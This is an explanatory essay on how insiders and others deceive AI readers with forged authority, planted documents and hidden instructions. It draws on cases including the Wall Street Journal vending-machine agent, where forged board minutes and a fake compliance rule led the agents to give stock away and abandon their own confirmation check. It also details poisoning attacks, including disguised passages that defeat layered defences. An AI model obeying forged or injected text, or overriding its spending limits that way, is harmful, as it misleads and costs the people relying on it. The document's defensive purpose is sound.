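A head of operations who revises his memo until the AI's briefing no longer mentions the failed motors is still submitting his own memo under his own name. Anyone with ordinary permission to save files could go further, without breaking into any system, by forging a document from someone more senior, planting false evidence or hiding a command in a file. Each deception works because the AI wrongly treats the text as a genuine document, real evidence or a legitimate instruction.

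| Deceit | What the AI reader takes the text to be | In the supplier decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forged authority | A message from the person it names, who had the right to send it | A false note in which the finance director withdraws the objection |
| Planted false content | True, because it is in the company's files | An invented test report in which no motor failed |
| Hidden instructions | A command from the user | Text in the memo that tells the AI reader to leave out the finance note |

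Hidden instructions are a form of *prompt injection*, text in a document that an AI reader treats as an instruction rather than content. The language model receives the executive's request and the documents as one stretch of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which sentences to obey.

Forged letters and invented reports fool people too, but someone who doubts a note from the finance director can phone him. An AI reader can often check only the company's files, where the forger may have planted other documents that support the note.

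### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic invited the Wall Street Journal to test an AI agent that had already run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the three weeks that followed. Andon Labs, a start-up that develops businesses run by AI agents, built the system.

The agent, Claudius, had $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from journalists on Slack. The shop was a cabinet and a fridge with a touch screen for payment but no locks or sensors, so a journalist, Joanna Stern, stocked it and recorded what was inside. Claudius therefore had almost no information about the office except what people told it.

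The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a person had to approve its purchases. While only a few people were using it, it refused to order a PlayStation 5 or sell cigarettes. Then the newspaper gave nearly 70 journalists access. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour event where everything would be free.

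Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, made the false compliance claim. He told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging. The rule was fake, but all prices dropped to zero. Around the same time, Claudius approved the purchase of a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The staff later returned the PlayStation, and the article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars.

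The second version ran on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could spend up to $80 on an order without approval. A second agent, called Seymour Cash, supervised it as chief executive. For a while, Claudius turned down requests for lower prices and special orders.

Long then showed it a PDF that seemed to prove the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She also forged minutes of a board meeting and named colleagues as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit.

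At first, both agents responded well. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like an attempt to usurp its authority. Seymour replied that Claudius should not accept orders based on the minutes until one of four named people had confirmed the meeting. After the two agents exchanged more messages, Seymour accepted the board's decision anyway, and everything was free again.

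The agents had therefore recognized the forgery and chosen a sensible check, but they didn't stick to it. The check was also weaker than it looked, because one of the four people was called Rob. He was presumably the one who had invented the compliance rule, and he might have confirmed a fictitious meeting.

### How the companies explained the failure

Anthropic and Andon Labs said Claudius might have failed because its context window, the limited space for a model's input, had filled up. As instructions and conversations accumulate, a model can lose track of its goals and rules. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, added that this model had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic's customers use.

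Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the trials in its offices, suggests a different cause. It traces many of the problems to training that rewards models for being helpful, which made the agents do business like friends who want to be nice. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic had also added no new defences against manipulation.

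Earlier incidents support this second explanation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in offices where people tried to fool the agents almost every day. It calls all of the agents "very sycophantic". One created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer chairman. At Anthropic, an employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive agent. Claudius believed this, confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that a human employee had won the job. The people running the project had to take back control.

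None of that required a forged document. Long's PDF may have mattered less than the agents' tendency to go along with whatever a user told them.

The newsroom test can't show whether the cause was a full context window or the agent's training, because Long's forged minutes came after many other messages. Showing the same minutes to an agent with an empty chat history would help. If the full context window was the problem, the new agent should reject them. If it accepted them too, the training would be the more likely cause.

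### What a playful test can show

The journalists had permission to break the system and enjoyed doing so. A failed attempt had no consequences for them, so they could keep trying until something worked. Their success shows that forged authority can defeat an AI agent, and that a second agent built on the same model may not prevent it. It can't show how often employees would try this at work, or how often they would succeed at a company with proper spending controls.

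An employee with a contract at stake would risk losing their job, which should deter many people. But the journalists did not try to hide what they had done, and dozens of colleagues saw the prices fall to zero. Someone who forged a note from the finance director would want it to affect one briefing and then go unnoticed.

A later agent from Andon Labs did better against a forgery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 journalists at Fortune tested Vendo, an agent buying supplies for a conference. One editor used AI to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that mentioned senior Fortune staff and said the request had official approval, but Vendo rejected it.

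This is encouraging, but Vendo may have rejected what the letter asked for without recognizing that it was fake. The journalists had also been asking for firearms and marijuana, and comments by Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, suggest that the letter was another attempt to get forbidden goods. A better test would use a forged letter to support an ordinary request, such as a change of supplier.

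Vendo also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. The journalist may have had no right to give that instruction, but a company needs an agent that can tell false instructions from genuine ones, and refusing both doesn't show that Vendo can. It mishandled honest requests too, losing track of several orders, recording items as bought when they weren't, and ordering everything the night before the conference.

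Petersson says the original machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring. Andon's larger ventures have struggled for reasons unrelated to forgery. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a September report that a shop run by Andon's agent Luna had gone from $100,000 to $60,000 in about five months, and that its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

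### Planting documents in a shared store

Claudius received its forgeries in a chat, but in most companies it would be easier to save a false document where the AI reader will find it later. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 studies, dated May 2020 to April 2026, on the security of systems that search a document store before they answer. Most of the attacks begin by planting content, but very few of the defences operate at that stage.

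| Where the attack or defence begins | Attack studies | Defence studies |
|---|---|---|
| In the document store, before any search | 42 | 4 |
| During the search | 5 | 12 |
| In the passages already retrieved | 1 | 21 |
| In access to private information | 16 | 19 |

Some attacks change the answer to one question. Others push all answers about a topic in one direction, or make the system refuse to answer. Some plant false records in an agent's memory, where they can affect its actions in later sessions. Hidden instructions inside a planted document count as planting in this table, because Xu and colleagues classify each attack by where it starts.

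In one well-known attack, researchers planted five passages for each question and succeeded 97% of the time on one set of questions. They knew the questions in advance and could add text to the document store, conditions that an outsider would find hard to meet. The head of operations routinely meets both, since he can save files there and knows that the executive will ask which supplier should make the motors.

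Many of the later defences look for passages that seem odd or disagree with the majority. Fluent text on the right subject doesn't seem odd, and the majority can also mislead. In the earlier search example, all five selected passages came from operations, so a defence that relied on the majority would have favoured operations' account even if operations had invented its test results.

Another gap is in defences against broad attacks. Of the 64 attack studies, 31 aimed for a broad effect on future questions or tried to extract unknown records, but only two of the 56 defences addressed threats on that scale. These figures reflect what researchers chose to study, so they don't measure how often people plant documents in real companies.

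### Corrupted maintenance instructions

Engineers often work from runbooks, which are written instructions for dealing with faults. Dozens of people may be able to edit a runbook, and an AI reader may treat it as authoritative. *TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested what happens when somebody corrupts a runbook.

Researchers built a system to diagnose faults on a small cluster of computers and deliberately caused four kinds of failure, such as a program running out of memory. A language model read the logs, system records and runbooks, named the cause and recommended an action. The corrupted runbook contained an instruction to delete the whole section of the cluster in which the application was running.

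A guard checked every runbook for suspicious patterns before the model could read it. It rejected the corrupted file in all 80 runs with the guard on. In another 20 runs with the guard off, the file reached the model each time, but the model never recommended the deletion. Its diagnoses were right in 85% of these runs, compared with 90% in 20 matching runs with the guard on, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

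Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the guard made no difference to the outcome in this experiment. They attribute the model's resistance to concrete evidence in the logs that contradicted the runbook. Claudius had no comparable evidence about whether the board had met.

The result covers one model and one conspicuously worded attack. The attack failed in all 20 attempts, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. The guard checks for exactly this type of wording. The researchers expect a subtler version to get past it, but have not tested whether the model would follow one. Their system also only gives advice, so an engineer could still have refused to delete anything.

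An early version of the system made a mistake that may be more relevant to the supplier decision. It often failed to collect the record of why a program had stopped. Without that record, the model gave a wrong diagnosis and rated its confidence at 0.8. An insider could cause the same kind of confident error by keeping a decisive record out of the files, and a guard would have no corrupted document to reject.

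### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some academic authors are known to have tried to deceive AI readers for their own benefit. Before a conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it, and some reviewers have been using language models to do this. In 2025 it emerged that some authors had hidden instructions in their papers, in text that a person would be unlikely to notice, so that an AI would write a favourable review.

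The authors had every right to submit a paper, just as the head of operations has every right to submit a memo, and some felt wronged. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes how a reviewer suspected of using AI ignored one author's follow-up questions and recommended rejection, although two other reviewers were leaning towards acceptance. The editors didn't replace the reviewer. The author was among those who began hiding instructions.

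A finance department might reason in the same way. If the AI reader kept leaving out the department's warnings, finance could feel justified in hiding a command in its documents to include them. The executive might make a better decision, but finance would have taken control of her briefing without telling her.

In a 2025 statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded that hiding a prompt to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even though it had banned its reviewers from using language models for their reviews. ICML compared such prompts to bribes, which are wrong to offer even if the reviewer is not allowed to accept them. But it permitted hidden prompts meant to detect AI use.

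According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the organizers of the 2026 conference used that method themselves, putting hidden prompts into every submitted paper. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that they detected 506 reviewers who had used a language model after agreeing not to. They rejected 497 papers connected to 398 of these reviewers, who were taking part in an arrangement in which authors review one another's work. In the announcement, the organizers said they were not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews.

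NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid prompts in papers. Sara Atito, a researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organizers' copy of her own paper. She called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that doesn't solve the larger problems of peer review, while the organizer who led ICML's effort called them "viable and feasible". NeurIPS had to tell reviewers not to penalize a paper if they noticed the hidden text, since they might have blamed the author for it.

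These cases show that authors with a strong enough motive will try to manipulate an AI reader. They are weaker evidence of how well it works, because a hidden instruction has no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper personally. They are also little evidence of how common the practice is. According to the blog, some authors had uploaded their source files to a public archive, where anyone could find the instructions. Authors who removed them before uploading would be much harder to catch.

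### Why insiders are hard to stop

Passwords and firewalls keep unauthorized people out of a company's files, but they don't stop the head of operations from writing a misleading memo about suppliers. Writing about suppliers is part of his job, so the memo looks like normal work. Someone on the IT team would have even less need to disguise the manipulation, because they could change the AI reader's standing instructions directly.

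An insider can steer an AI's briefing without lying. A filter that catches false statements and hidden commands won't flag a memo that influences the briefing only through emphasis and repetition. An outside attacker who wanted the same result would first have to get a document into the internal document store, and might have to forge an employee's name to make it credible.

Even when a document is plainly wrong, it can be hard to prove that its author meant to deceive. An employee can say that a false test report was an early draft or that they saved it in the wrong folder, and sometimes this will be true. Hidden text isn't conclusive either, as the case of the innocent NeurIPS authors shows.

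Automatic detection would produce many false accusations if deceit is rare. Suppose 50 of a company's 10,000 documents are deliberately deceptive. A detector catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones, which is 199 documents. Only 40 of the 239 flagged documents would be deceptive, so a manager who treated every flag as proof would accuse about five honest authors for each dishonest one.

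Insiders do have some disadvantages. They usually work under their own names, many file systems record who changed what, and they can lose their jobs. Their colleagues may know the truth. The finance director would immediately recognize a forged withdrawal of his objection if someone showed him the briefing before the executive signed.

Few confirmed workplace cases are public, and the best documented, the vending machine, was a test the newspaper had agreed to. The hidden prompts were real attempts to gain an advantage, but they targeted conference reviewers, not an employer. A company that catches an employee deceiving its AI reader has little reason to announce it, and many companies may never notice such deception.

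Cases that do become public may also be hard to recognize in the records. The vending machine case is *Incident 1313* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI. Its automatic classification lists the AI as the cause, the harm as unintentional and the type of failure as a lack of capability or robustness. Someone searching the register for deception by employees could easily miss it, even though forged board minutes made everything free the second time.

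## How models and systems should treat documents

Several behaviours would limit what an author can gain from an AI reader, whether by deceit or by ordinary emphasis. One is asking a named person to confirm a document, as the Wall Street Journal's vending-machine agents first planned to do with the forged board minutes. The evidence is much stronger for some of these behaviours than for others.

| Behaviour | What it guards against | Evidence |
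|---|---|---|
| Treat document text as evidence, not as orders | Hidden instructions | Fairly strong: hidden commands usually fail against 2026 models |
| Name who wrote each claim and what they stand to gain | Slanted claims that look like neutral findings | Indirect: readers can correct for a slant they expect |
| Keep caveats and dissent | Conditional claims that turn into firm ones | Moderate: instructions to keep context reduced decision flips on company filings |
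| Point out when several documents share one origin | Repetition that looks like confirmation | Limited: retraining reduced the effect in one small model |
| Look for a source independent of the author | False or selective evidence | Suggestive: a model that could read system logs ignored a corrupted runbook |
| Ask a person before acting on a claimed change of authority | Forged approvals and withdrawals | Weak: the vending-machine agents chose this check, then dropped it |

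### Instructions inside documents

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its published rules for its models, ranks instructions by source in the October 2025 version. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its adjustable ones, then instructions from the application's developer, then those from the user. Instructions in file attachments, quoted text and search results have no authority by default. If the operations memo contains the sentence "leave out the finance note", the model should treat it as information about the memo and not obey it.

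However, a user can give a document authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, an employee asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki. Someone has tampered with the page, adding steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The assistant should point out these steps and ask for confirmation before it changes anything. In general, it should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about any that may be intended but could do serious harm. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state its assumption prominently.

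Location also affects how much trust a file deserves. OpenAI considers a file of instructions for AI agents in the current project folder more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder. Judging files by location is more useful against outsiders than against the head of operations, who can save a file in the right folder.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a newer version of the Model Spec, from August 18, 2026. The main changes concern conversations with teenagers, questions based on false or unsupported premises, and clarity about what a model can do. The guidance on false premises could matter for a briefing. If the executive reads a forged note and asks why finance changed its mind, a good answer would first address whether finance changed its mind at all.

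Anthropic's constitution for Claude also uses the term "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. The Decoder lists them as Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users, so writing a memo that Claude later reads doesn't make someone a principal.

Both sets of rules rank the channels that text arrives through, but a company also has to distinguish between people who use the same channel. The journalists who talked Claudius into giving away its stock did much of it by chat, as users. At the appliance company, the finance director and the head of operations could both be users of the same assistant, but only the finance director may withdraw finance's objection. The model needs a reliable list of who may approve what. Under OpenAI's ranking, that list naturally belongs in the developer's instructions, which users can't override.

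Rules about which instructions to follow also don't make a summary balanced. "Supplier A's motors are reliable" isn't an instruction, so a model could obey all these rules and still repeat the claim without mentioning the failures. More broadly, OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty and give users the information they need to decide for themselves, and it warns against avoiding topics in ways that would shut viewpoints out of public life. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants Claude to give people real information and treat them as intelligent adults. But these aims don't determine whether the loan or the delivery schedule gets the last line of a half-page briefing. The appliance company could decide that itself by adding a developer instruction to include the strongest objection and the reason for it.

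Models don't always follow the published rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Model Spec, with another model as the grader. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newest model tested, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87%. The prompts were simple, everyday requests, without adversarial tricks or tasks in which a model acts on its own, so the scores are weak evidence of how these models would handle a forged note.

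### How often hidden instructions still work

Developers test resistance to prompt injection separately and publish the results in system cards, which are reports that accompany new models and describe their abilities and risks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026. The Decoder covers Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and VentureBeat covers the older Opus 4.6, from February.

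| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A user tries to override higher-ranking instructions | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in emails, files and other content | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios with a web browser | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
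| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

The tests differ too much to show which company's models are safer, but they do show progress. On the benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm, the rate was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes another of its models, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an external benchmark of instructions hidden in content. Training seems to explain part of the progress. OpenAI found that models trained to rank instructions by how much they trust the source were better at resisting commands hidden in tool results.

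The number of attempts matters inside a company because the head of operations can test drafts on the same assistant the executive uses. If each attempt had a 3.77% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 18 of them would give him about an even chance. They probably aren't independent, because at 17.8% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the actual success rate after 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 without safeguards was 78.6%. Some defences seem to hold however often an attacker tries, but OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

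These tests also don't cover a memo that misleads only through emphasis, because it contains no hidden command.

### Merging positions before writing the summary

A language model normally selects which opinions to keep while it writes a summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps. A formula combines the opinions, and the language model only puts the result into words. The researchers tested the system on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, where critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect of roughly 40% of films.

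The system works in three steps:

1. A language model reads each review and records the critic's opinion of up to seven aspects of the film, such as the plot, the performances and the pacing.
2. Software searches for the overall description of the film that disagrees as little as possible with the reviews taken together.
3. A language model turns each merged opinion into a short statement and combines the statements into a paragraph.

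For a possible description ω and reviews *K*₁ to *K*ₙ, the total disagreement is

*D*(ω) = *f*(*d*(ω, *K*₁), …, *d*(ω, *K*ₙ))

where *d* measures how far the description is from one review, and *f* combines these distances, for instance by adding them. The software picks the description with the smallest total. If several tie, it averages them.

Suppose the question is whether Supplier A is a safe choice for the whole contract. Operations thinks so and finance doesn't. Each answer, "safe" or "unsafe", conflicts with one document, so the two answers tie and their average is a mixed verdict. That verdict still reflects the disagreement, even though one document is 40 times as long as the other.

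The researchers compared this with a method called Fusion-of-N, in which the language model reads all the reviews and combines them itself. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including how clearly they showed that critics disagreed:

| Model that wrote the summary | Model combines the reviews | Formula combines the opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
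| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The formula greatly improved the Llama models' summaries and made little difference to the Qwen models'. With the formula, GPT-5 showed disagreement less clearly but represented positive and negative opinions more accurately (7.60 compared with 7.06). A company with a strong model may therefore get better results by giving it all the documents and asking it to show where they conflict. The formula's main advantage is that the result depends less on which model the company uses.

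The researchers also read summaries for 50 films and saw much the same pattern. This check is limited because they chose films on which the methods' scores clearly differed, and they were judging their own system.

An office would need to adapt the design, because the system records whether a critic liked the plot but not why, and its summary doesn't name the critic. The office's software would also have to store reasons and authors, or it would record finance's objection without the loan that prompted it. The researchers chose the seven aspects with the help of software that finds common topics in the reviews. If the appliance company chose aspects this way from its supplier files, the list might include motors and delivery but not a supplier's debts, because only finance has mentioned them.

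Operations could also influence the count by writing more documents. If it filed two more in favour of Supplier A, the answer "safe" would contradict one document and "unsafe" would contradict three. If the software simply added up these contradictions and treated every opinion as yes or no, it would choose "safe", and the dissent would disappear. Counting each department once would prevent this.

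### Three defences that can fail together

Merging opinions doesn't help if some documents are fake. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tries to protect an AI reader from planted documents with three layers of defence. The first screens each document for suspicious text before it enters the store. The second reorders the retrieved passages by trust, based on their recorded origin, agreement with one another and relevance to the question. Relevance counts least because an attacker can control it most easily. In the third, three language models from different companies answer the question, and if they disagree, the system searches once more.

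The researchers tested the system against an existing attack, using a collection of 2.68 million passages. The attack plants five passages for each of 100 questions and succeeds when the system gives the false answer the attacker wanted. The researchers then made the planted passages harder to spot by removing the exact wording of the question and adding a plausible title, without changing the false claims.

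| Attack | Success without defences | Success with all three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 1% |
| Disguised, same collection | 56% | 62% |
| Disguised, second collection (HotpotQA) | 86% | 85% |

The disguise got all 500 planted passages in the test past the screening, and the other two layers then gave almost no protection. Anyone who knew what the screening looked for could have written the disguise without special skill.

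Both later layers rely on the retrieved passages as a group. If most of the passages repeat the same false claim, a check for agreement counts against a true passage because it disagrees with the rest. The three models also read the same passages, so one set of planted text can mislead them all, and their agreement shows only that the evidence is consistent. When all the passages were planted, the models' agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 and the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time.

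An attacker may not need to plant a majority of the retrieved passages. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the later layers to work as long as less than half were planted, but the tipping point was about 21% in one collection, 25% in another and 56% in the third. When one of five retrieved passages (20%) was planted, the attack succeeded 13% of the time. When two were planted, it succeeded 42% of the time. One likely reason a minority can be enough is that a planted passage answers the question directly, while a genuine one may mention the answer only in passing.

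They think a different design, RobustRAG, has a sounder basis. It answers the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can't affect how the model reads the others. In the supplier search, though, all five passages came from operations, so five separate answers would still favour Supplier A. The software would have to search for passages by other authors and give each author one vote.

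An insider can also change a genuine document. Mohanty and colleagues describe research on a different system in which someone with valid access changes a published tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The edit barely changes the passage's embedding (the cosine similarity between the two versions is above 0.999), and they say their own three layers aren't designed to catch it. If someone changed "nine failed" to "one failed" in the operations memo, the AI reader would need to compare the memo with another record, such as the engineer's log.

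### The supplier briefing, rewritten

Suppose someone in operations has saved a forged note in which the finance director withdraws the objection to Supplier A. An AI reader that took every document at face value might write this:

> Operations recommends Supplier A after a month of tests showed that its motors are reliable. Delivery should take eight weeks. Finance initially preferred Supplier B but has withdrawn its objection. The recommendation is to approve Supplier A.

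With the six behaviours from the start of this section, the briefing might look like this:

> Operations recommends Supplier A. Finance prefers Supplier B, which costs more. Operations is responsible for starting production on time, and finance for limiting the company's losses. The files don't show which choice is better. Finance objects to Supplier A because it has a loan due in March that exceeds its cash, so deliveries could stop during the contract. Supplier A's published accounts confirm both figures but don't show whether the lender will extend the loan. An operations engineer ran 200 of Supplier A's motors for a month, and nine failed, six of them in one hot test chamber that may have been faulty. The memo, the site-visit notes and the slides all describe the motors as reliable, but they all rely on this test, and the files contain no outside test. Operations expects delivery in eight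 weeks, but on its last three contracts goods arrived two, three and four weeks later than it forecast. According to a note saved on Tuesday from an operations account, the finance director has withdrawn the objection. He has not confirmed this, so I suggest asking him before relying on it. No contract has gone out.

The accounts are the only evidence here that neither department wrote. They support finance's claim about the loan but don't show how serious it is, so the executive now has to ask. The briefing also makes no recommendation. She might find this less convenient, but the evidence doesn't clearly favour either supplier, and a recommendation would hide that.

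If operations had never recorded the nine failures, the briefing could have warned her only that there was no outside test.

### What these behaviours cost

The new briefing is just under 200 words, about six times as long as the first, but still fits on half a page. A decision involving a dozen departments and 50 documents would be harder to summarize. If the AI reader named every author and kept every caveat, the briefing could become so long that the executive would only skim it. The AI reader would again have to choose what to include, and might have room for only one of two caveats, one about a typing error and the other about a loan. A sensible test is whether the caveat could change the decision.

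Checks on authority also take time. Suppose 200 messages a week seem to change who has approved or opposed something, and one of them is forged. If someone spends three minutes confirming each, the checks take ten hours a week. If the AI reader requests confirmation only for the ten messages that would lead to a payment or a contract, they take half an hour. It could mark the others as unconfirmed in the briefing, as it did with the note from finance, and let the person reading it decide whether to check.

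OpenAI warns in the Model Spec that asking users to confirm trivial steps could teach them to approve everything automatically. It prefers easily reversed steps and an agreed scope for each task, with limits on time, money and tools. Such an agreement could let the AI reader draft a contract with Supplier A but not send it.

Some of the burden of these checks falls on honest employees. If the finance director really has withdrawn his objection, he may resent having to prove it to an AI. An engineer with an unusual but accurate result may face more questions than a colleague whose report matches everyone else's. The AI reader should therefore describe what it has and hasn't confirmed, without suggesting that anyone is lying. For example, it can tell the executive that the note came from an account in operations, which the executive can check, but it shouldn't add that operations may have forged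 the note.

Naming what authors stand to gain is the most delicate of the six behaviours, because the AI reader's choices can favour one side. If the head of operations gets a bonus for starting production early and the finance director would be blamed for a failed supplier, a briefing that mentioned only the bonus would lead the executive to discount the operations department's argument more than the finance department's. Deciding which motives to mention would give the AI reader some of the influence that Pettigrew's gatekeeper had over the computer purchase.

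Applying the same rule to every author is probably safest. The AI reader could state each department's responsibilities and any interests its staff have formally declared, and leave out motives it has inferred from people's emails. It should report these to the person who asked for the briefing and take no further action. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to adopt goals of their own, including enforcing laws or morality, so an AI reader that follows it shouldn't investigate the head of operations on its own initiative.

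Someone still has to decide which interests count. If the finance department writes the rule, the department may define an interest as a bonus or a shareholding. That definition would cover the head of operations but not finance's wish to avoid blame, so a briefing that followed the rule exactly would still favour finance.

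## Working norms, permissions and audit trails

An organization has to decide for itself whose interests count, whatever model it uses. It also has to decide which documents executives must read in full, who approves minutes, who may change a file, and what record to keep of each decision. These rules can help even when a model doesn't follow its developer's guidance.

### Reading the original

A rule that executives read the originals before major decisions guards against everything a summary can drop, including Supplier A's loan. The difficulty is deciding which decisions are major. Suppose reading both supplier documents takes two hours and costs the company £400 of the executive's time. With the invented figures used earlier, she chooses correctly 90% of the time after reading both documents and 75% of the time after reading only the briefing. Reading then prevents a mistake in 15% of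 cases, so it pays whenever the wrong supplier would cost the company more than

£400 / 0.15 ≈ £2,700

A motor contract easily passes this test, as would many decisions that executives now make from a summary. The price of a decision matters, but so does how hard it is to reverse.

For smaller decisions, she could read the originals in one case out of ten, chosen at random. If an author buried a caveat in every memo, there would be a 65% chance that she would read at least one of his next ten in full. He couldn't draft honestly only for the memos she reads, because he wouldn't know in advance which ones they were.

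A reminder to check AI output is much weaker than a rule requiring it. DSIT put a note under every Redbox answer saying that models make mistakes, and the Department for Business and Trade told its users to verify all outputs. *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something* (Saunders, 2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers, only 23 of whom had ever checked a source that an AI tool cited.

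### Minutes that participants approve

AI minutes can leave out an objection or give too much space to a speaker who knows which phrases the software picks up. Asking participants to approve the minutes gives them a chance to correct these errors. The Government of Western Australia's *Artificial intelligence and record keeping* (2026) calls for documenting who is responsible for checking that records are accurate. The *Guideline for MS Team Meeting Recordings* (2026) from RIMPA, an association of records managers, advises against replacing formal minutes with Microsoft Teams recordings and transcripts.

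An article on the legal site Mondaq suggests stopping the software from automatically sending its raw output to everyone, so that the meeting's owner can edit and approve it first. This keeps errors from spreading, but it also gives the owner the power over the record that minute-takers used to have. If the head of operations called the supplier meeting, he would approve the account of finance's objection. It would be safer for anyone who objected to approve the lines about their own objection.

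Asking participants to approve a meeting summary works only if they notice what is missing. In a study of 35 meetings that Saunders describes, human annotators found information missing from 97% of a model's summaries. The model is now outdated, so the percentage is weak evidence about current tools, but omissions remain harder to spot than false statements. It is therefore better to ask participants which decision or objection is missing than to ask whether the summary is correct.

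Some attendees may have missed the discussion of the loan, so they can't tell that the minutes omit it. Saunders reports a Microsoft trial with 7,137 workers at 66 companies, in which people with an AI assistant that recapped meetings were more likely to join over five minutes late and leave over ten minutes early.

### A transcript in a California court

A federal court in California dealt with an unapproved AI record in *Camarillo Hospitality LLC v. G6 Hospitality LLC*. Camarillo runs motels under G6's brands, Motel 6 and Studio 6. It accused G6 of withholding money from online bookings, and a state court ordered G6 to release the money. After the case moved to federal court, Camarillo asked the judge, Jennifer Thurston, to enforce that order.

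She told the two sides to meet and narrow their differences. Lathrop GPM's *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt*, a law firm's account of the ruling, explains that the meeting made things worse. Camarillo filed transcripts of the Teams call, which the notetaking service Otter.ai had generated automatically, and argued that they contained admissions by G6. G6's lawyer replied that he had not consented to the recording and that it broke California law. According to Saunders, logging in had set off the recording without anyone starting it, and both sides later received an email offering them the transcript.

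In an order of April 24, 2026, which Saunders quotes, Thurston refused to consider the transcripts because "no party has made any effort to demonstrate its accuracy or trustworthiness". Saunders writes that the judge "checked" the transcript, but the reason she gave was this lack of evidence, not any errors she had found. Lathrop GPM adds that both sides seemed generally unfamiliar with how Otter.ai worked.

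Camarillo still won its most important point. Buchalter's *Camarillo Hospitality LLC v. G6 Hospitality LLC* (2026) notes that nobody disputed that G6 failed to release $406,958 on time. The court gave G6 48 hours to pay or explain why it was not in contempt, but rejected most of Camarillo's other complaints, partly because the evidence was unclear.

This is one trial judge's ruling in a dispute about payments, and it doesn't prevent courts from accepting AI transcripts. But the judge's reason would also apply to a company's internal records. If finance claims in May that it warned about the loan in October, an automatic transcript may not settle the dispute unless someone can explain how the software made it. A two-line minute that both departments approved the same day would probably be more useful.

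### Dissent and a second memo

To keep summaries from leaving out objections, the company could reserve space for dissent in every briefing. The person who objects would write up to 60 words, which the software would copy in unchanged so that no model could weaken them. If nobody objected, the space would list the people who had a chance to.

The objector has to write this text, because otherwise operations could pick a weak objection to its own proposal. Even then, people might fill the space with something trivial out of habit. If several departments object, they will compete for the 60 words, so someone will have to choose between them or allow more space.

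A place for dissent helps only if someone has looked for problems. Finance wrote its note on its own initiative, and might have been too busy to do so for another purchase. For major decisions, the company could require a second memo from a unit whose interests conflict with the recommending unit's. Finance will take the blame if a supplier fails, so it has a reason to look for evidence that operations leaves out.

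The two units should write to the same page limit, before they see each other's text. With five pages each, both would have about ten passages in the store, whereas in the original example one had 80 and the other had two. Neither would then have an advantage in the search just because it had written more.

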